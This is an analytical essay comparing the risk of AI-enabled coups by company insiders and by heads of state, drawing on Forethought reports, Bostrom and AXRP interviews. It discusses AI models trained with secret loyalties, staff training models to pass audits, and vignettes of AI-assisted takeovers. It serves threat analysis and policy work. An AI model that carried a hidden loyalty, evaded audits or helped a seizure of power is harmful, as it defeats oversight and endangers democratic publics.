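An audit for hidden loyalties needs someone with the authority to order it. That would often be the government, whose leaders might want to misuse AI themselves. How insiders rank therefore also depends on political questions: who will control the leading projects, how relevant past coups are, what executives would be willing to do, and what counts as seizing power.

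### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough research note on whether western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the version they posted on a forum, Davidson and Hadshar credit Davidson with the original thinking, so his 2025 interviews are not independent support for the note's conclusions.

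If western companies merged into a single project, they would no longer race one another, though teams inside it still might. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could slow several companies down without a merger. They also think competition has some benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before it builds superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States. If the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, it would also find it politically harder to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain. A merged project would have fewer systems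 to protect and more help from the government, but spies would have a stronger reason to attack it and might start sooner.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other western project would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and without competitors the merged project would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, whereas several projects would each get less of the president's attention and keep more independence.

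A merger could include safeguards. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But companies with competitors have to sell good products to survive, whereas a government could drop these safeguards. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good.

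A merger could make both domestic routes more dangerous, because the head of the project would have more power than any company executive has now, and the president would be closer to that power. Which danger grew more would depend on who could dismiss the head of the project and who could see how he was using the AI.

Davidson thought that several regulated projects would be best, but that a well-designed national project could still be better than the arrangements of 2025. He based this view on two weaknesses in those arrangements, which he described to AXRP. Little stopped a company from preparing a coup, and no explicit check stopped the president from demanding AI without guardrails for use throughout the government and army. If there were only a few companies, they might not be able to refuse. He still thought two companies would be much better than one, because each could train its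 AI separately and use it to check the other's for hidden loyalties.

Filan suggested that employees who move between companies might also be a protection, since they take knowledge with them and would talk about anything alarming. Davidson thought that even if nobody changed jobs, a company that told all its staff to keep quiet about a coup would fail, because they have friends outside. He agreed that employees changing jobs helps keep companies at a similar level. Leaks and movement between companies both become weaker protections as AI replaces employees.

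### Keeping the government out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries more about governments taking over the companies. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies with shareholders all over the world should develop AGI under government safety rules. Governments would promise not to nationalise a company or tax it punitively. A company could also spread its data centres across several countries, so that if its host government broke these promises, the other countries could seize the data centres on their territory. Bostrom calls his proposal "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction.

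He doubts that a nationalised project would stay under democratic control. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't find out until after Franklin Roosevelt died.

Bostrom also argues that a nationalised project would be less fair to the rest of the world. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared the project equally and nobody else had any part in it, the coefficient would be

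1 − 0.042 = 0.958

compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of shares worldwide. By this measure even the very unequal stock market spreads influence more widely than an American state project would.

But the coefficient describes who owns the shares, and a coup depends on who controls the company. In one version of Bostrom's plan, ordinary shares have one vote each and a special class, which founders might receive, has 1,000 votes each, numbers he offers only as an illustration. Founders with only 0.1% of all shares would then have just over half the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares (100 votes to 99.9). Bostrom would like votes to be widely distributed too, but even then a chief executive could have millions of shareholders, none of them able to supervise the company effectively.

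The number of companies also matters here, and Bostrom takes no side on it. In his single-company version, friendly governments might subsidize the chosen company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. This would protect the company from the president by giving it a long lead, but company insiders are most dangerous when their company has such a lead. The version with several companies avoids that lead and looks safer on both counts, though any one company would then have less power to hold back a harmful product that a competitor was willing to sell.

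Forethought has also published a case for a monopoly. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a body modelled largely on Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites together. Most of the benefit is supposed to come from the project being the only one developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A monopoly would remove the rival companies that Davidson and Hadshar rely on, so the proposal relies on member countries to watch one another instead.

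All these plans assume that the rules will still bind the project once it succeeds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion in which the first project could quickly automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. The project might then choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders. The paper presents this scenario as speculative. Anyone who finds it likely should rank insiders high, regardless of who legally owns the project, because the people running it at the time would make that decision. Handing the models to political leaders would replace the danger from insiders with the danger of a state-led coup.

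### When oversight moves the danger

A rule that restrains executives usually gives someone else, often an official, the power to refuse them. A government that can approve or forbid the largest training runs can use that power to stop a reckless company or to favour a loyal one. Bostrom mentions that the government might vet technical staff to keep out spies. A president who wanted an obedient AI could use the same process to remove the engineers most likely to object.

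In an invented example, a country without regulation has a 6% chance of an insider coup and a 4% chance of a state-led one. A new law lets the president's appointees decide who may build the most powerful systems, which cuts the insider risk to 2% but raises the state risk to 9%. The state is now the greater risk, and if the two coups can't both happen, the total risk has risen from 10% to 11%. If the law had given the decision to a body that the president couldn't control, the state risk might have stayed at 4%, and the total would have fallen to 6%.

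So it matters a great deal who gets the new power. In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies share information about their systems with employees, independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties, as well as the government. Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators is one such step. It wouldn't give the president new authority, but because it is voluntary, it would be easier to end than a legal arrangement.

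Forethought's report favours contracts that let the company and the government each veto especially dangerous uses of AI. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, so a company could refuse to supply AI that obeyed the president personally. Such terms could be added to existing contracts, including Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

However, this protection conflicts with the advice that armies buy AI from several companies. A president with several suppliers can buy from the least scrupulous, which is one reason the companies' bargaining position may be as weak as Davidson fears. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would remove the incentive to win business by offering looser ones, but the legislature would have to pass it and the president would have to obey it.

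Rules inside a company have less of this problem. Forethought suggests training AI to refuse to help executives escape the supervision of their board and shareholders, or to help anyone plant a secret loyalty, and neither rule benefits a president. Such rules are hard to write, though, because researchers developing audits need to build models with hidden loyalties to practise on. The system could allow this work but record it, so reviewers could later check whether it was part of the person's job, or it could require several people to approve it first.

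Somebody also has to interpret the rules. Davidson and his co-authors consider three ways for an AI to handle an unclear law or instruction, and each of them could give someone too much power:

- If the AI follows what the authors of the rule intended, the authors could have intentions that nobody else knows about.
- If it defers to a committee or court, that body could stage a coup itself.
- If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone could find a loophole.

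If a supreme court claimed all the powers of government today, soldiers would probably ignore it because they can recognise an absurd ruling. An AI trained to defer to the court would carry the ruling out. Davidson suggested on AXRP that the AI could instead predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. People already work with vague standards like this, and he thought AI could too.

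### What past coups show

The Forethought report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which soldiers or other elites took power by force or the threat of it. They almost never happened in mature democracies. 80,000 Hours adds that democracies can decline all the way into dictatorship but rarely do. Davidson told AXRP that many commentators thought the sort of decline that had happened in Venezuela and Hungary was happening "to a very large extent" in the United States.

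In nearly all these cases, the people taking power already had some public authority. Powell and Thyne's data set, which covers the same years, excludes company executives by definition, so it can't show that they never try. But the absence of any well-known case in a rich country is still some evidence. A president starts with an electoral mandate, command of the armed forces and a legal theory he can appeal to. Filan mentioned the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president personally controls the whole executive branch. He also thought American judges' preference for the text of the Constitution over its purpose might help a president who wanted a loyal robot army, since the text doesn't mention robots.

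An AI-assisted version of the old pattern needs little new hardware. In one of Forethought's vignettes, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted campaigns, and he prosecutes opponents selectively. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and hardly anyone can object.

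The usual reply is that the historical record depends on soldiers' loyalty to the constitution, and AI could replace the soldiers. Davidson pointed out that Donald Trump met resistance from the armed forces when he wanted their help against certain protests. Robots would resist only if somebody had designed them to. Elections may also protect people less. 80,000 Hours suggests that if technology changed fast enough, too much could happen between elections for voters to have much influence.

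This reply is a good reason not to apply old rates to the future, but it doesn't by itself justify ranking executives ahead of presidents, because automation removes an obstacle for presidents too. Automation does narrow the gap between them. Until now a president has had an army that might refuse an illegal order, while a company executive has had no army. With an automated army, either of them might need only to control the software. The president can demand that control openly, and the executive's company may be writing the code.

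Timing also matters. If AI can replace campaign staff and prosecutors several years before it can replace soldiers, presidents will benefit first and their historical lead will grow for a while. An analyst asking about the next five years can reasonably give the historical record more weight than one asking about the next thirty.

A government could also deliberately keep the old conditions in place. The Forethought report tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving any human uprising to human soldiers. Past coups would then remain a much better guide to future ones. The ban would protect a country from its president, and also from a company executive who had corrupted the weapons, if the ban still constrained them.

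### What executives would be willing to do

Davidson estimated that an executive would probably want a little more power, but thought that ordering an AI to be made secretly loyal would be a much bigger step. An analysis that ranks insiders high has to explain how someone would get from the first to the second.

Ordinary decisions can create an opportunity to seize power. In another Forethought vignette, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to obey ethical rules too, but the managers argue successfully that this would slow the work down. Nobody is plotting anything, but the company now has a system that would plant a secret loyalty on request if doing so broke no law.

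The ranking also depends on how many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. The Forethought report's guess is that many are. The head of a company gets access to its best AI by doing his job, while a president has to push for it and may meet resistance. The more opportunists there are, the more dangerous executives look by comparison. If most coups come from determined people, politicians may be the greater worry, since they have already spent years competing for power.

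The number of people who could try also matters. Suppose five companies are close to the frontier and each chief executive has a 5% chance of being willing to seize power. The chance that at least one of them is willing is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

Having several companies makes it more likely that at least one has a dangerous leader, and a single president would need to be several times as ruthless as the average chief executive to match that risk. But having several companies also gives a dangerous leader less of an advantage over the others.

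Insiders also include staff below the chief executive. Davidson thought the staff who do the last stage of training, which gives a model its personality and goals, might be well placed to give it a loyalty of their choosing. If they could read the code that another team used for testing, they could also teach the model to pass the tests. He recommended keeping such teams apart. Junior staff have less to gain from a coup than their boss and would find it harder to use a model they had altered, but there are more of them.

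People can go further out of fear than out of ambition. Reeves and Kastner's chief executive both start plotting because they fear what the government will do. These are stories, but the motive is believable, and it makes intent depend partly on who controls the projects. Threatening to nationalise a company might provoke the seizure of power that nationalisation was meant to prevent. Bostrom's guarantees against expropriation would reduce that fear, but they would also make a dangerous executive harder to remove.

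Measures that make discovery more likely should deter executives more than presidents. Davidson suggested that companies deposit a copy of each finished model in a secure place, where investigators could test it years later with better methods. A digital fingerprint would show whether the copy matched the model in use. An executive could no longer destroy the evidence, and would have to worry about being found out for the rest of his career. Davidson also wants employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. He was nervous about employees secretly altering a model to prevent coups, because that is very similar to planting a secret loyalty.

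### What counts as seizing power

The law is a poor test of what counts as seizing power with AI. According to the Forethought report, inserting a secret loyalty might not be technically illegal, and some activities that could help a plotter, such as lobbying, are legal. A president whose supporters control the legislature can also make many of his own steps legal.

Some illegal changes of power also turn out well. Filan pointed out that the United States began when part of the British state broke away unlawfully, and he worried that AI systems that follow the letter of the law could make countries too stable. Davidson thought this was a fair objection. If California declared independence and most Americans supported it, an automated army would still have to act one way or the other. Its designers would have chosen which beforehand, perhaps without realizing it, whereas today people would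 decide during the crisis.

The table below applies three possible definitions to five cases from the literature. The entries are judgements about each case, and the number of cases of each kind is not evidence of how often that kind would happen.

| Case | Route | Sudden, open and illegal | Nobody can remove the winner in practice | A handful of people make all the important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
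| Reeves surrounds the White House with robots | Insider | Yes | Yes | Possibly later |
| A president hacks the army's robots and disbands the legislature | State-led | Yes | Yes | Possibly later |
| A president removes one check after another, as in Venezuela | State-led | No | Yes, by the end | Only if the country comes to dominate others |
| Kastner's chief executive steers the government through loyal AI | Insider | No | Yes | Yes |
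| Hadshar's oligarchs decide policy while elections continue | Partly insider | No | Unclear | Yes |

The narrowest definition leaves out slow takeovers by presidents and quiet ones by executives. Since presidents have a long record of slow takeovers, it probably excludes more state-led cases than company-led ones. The middle definition includes both kinds of takeover and suits anyone mainly concerned about democracy in one country. The widest definition is close to what 80,000 Hours means by extreme power concentration. It adds people who grow rich from AI without breaking the law and drops dictators whose power ends at their own border, so it again tends to rank company insiders higher.

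A writer can therefore move insiders up the list by choosing a very narrow or very wide definition. Neither choice is dishonest, but two rankings with different definitions don't really disagree until someone applies them to the same cases.

### How the order can reverse

The next table combines the four political assumptions, using invented probabilities for one country over one period. Two of them, the attempt and its success, are the uncertain steps in Davidson's estimate, and the table adds control and definition. Each figure in the bottom row is the product of the figures above it.

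| | Set 1: insider | Set 1: state-led | Set 2: insider | Set 2: state-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets enough control over advanced AI | 50% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| That person tries to seize power | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The attempt works | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The result meets the definition | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| **Overall chance** | **3.0%** | **8.0%** | **9.6%** | **3.2%** |

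In set 1, the government supervises the companies closely, most executives want only influence, and a president's experience and legal authority still give him an advantage. Gradual and hidden takeovers count as seizures of power. In set 2, the companies stay independent, their leaders are as willing as politicians to go too far, and automation has removed the president's advantage. Only sudden, open takeovers count, which excludes half of the presidents' successful takeovers and a quarter of the executives'.

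The state-led route is about 2.7 times as likely as the insider route in set 1, and a third as likely in set 2. Replacing set 1's figures for control with those from set 2 doubles the insider route's chance relative to the state-led route, and so does replacing the figures for intent. Replacing the figures for the definition raises that relative chance by half, and replacing those for the chance of success raises it by a third. No single replacement makes the insider route more likely than the state-led one, but replacing any two of the figures for control, intent and definition does.

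If the two routes never succeed together, the totals are 11.0% and 12.8%. Both are close to Davidson's rough 10% for the United States, so people who agree with his estimate could still rank either route first.
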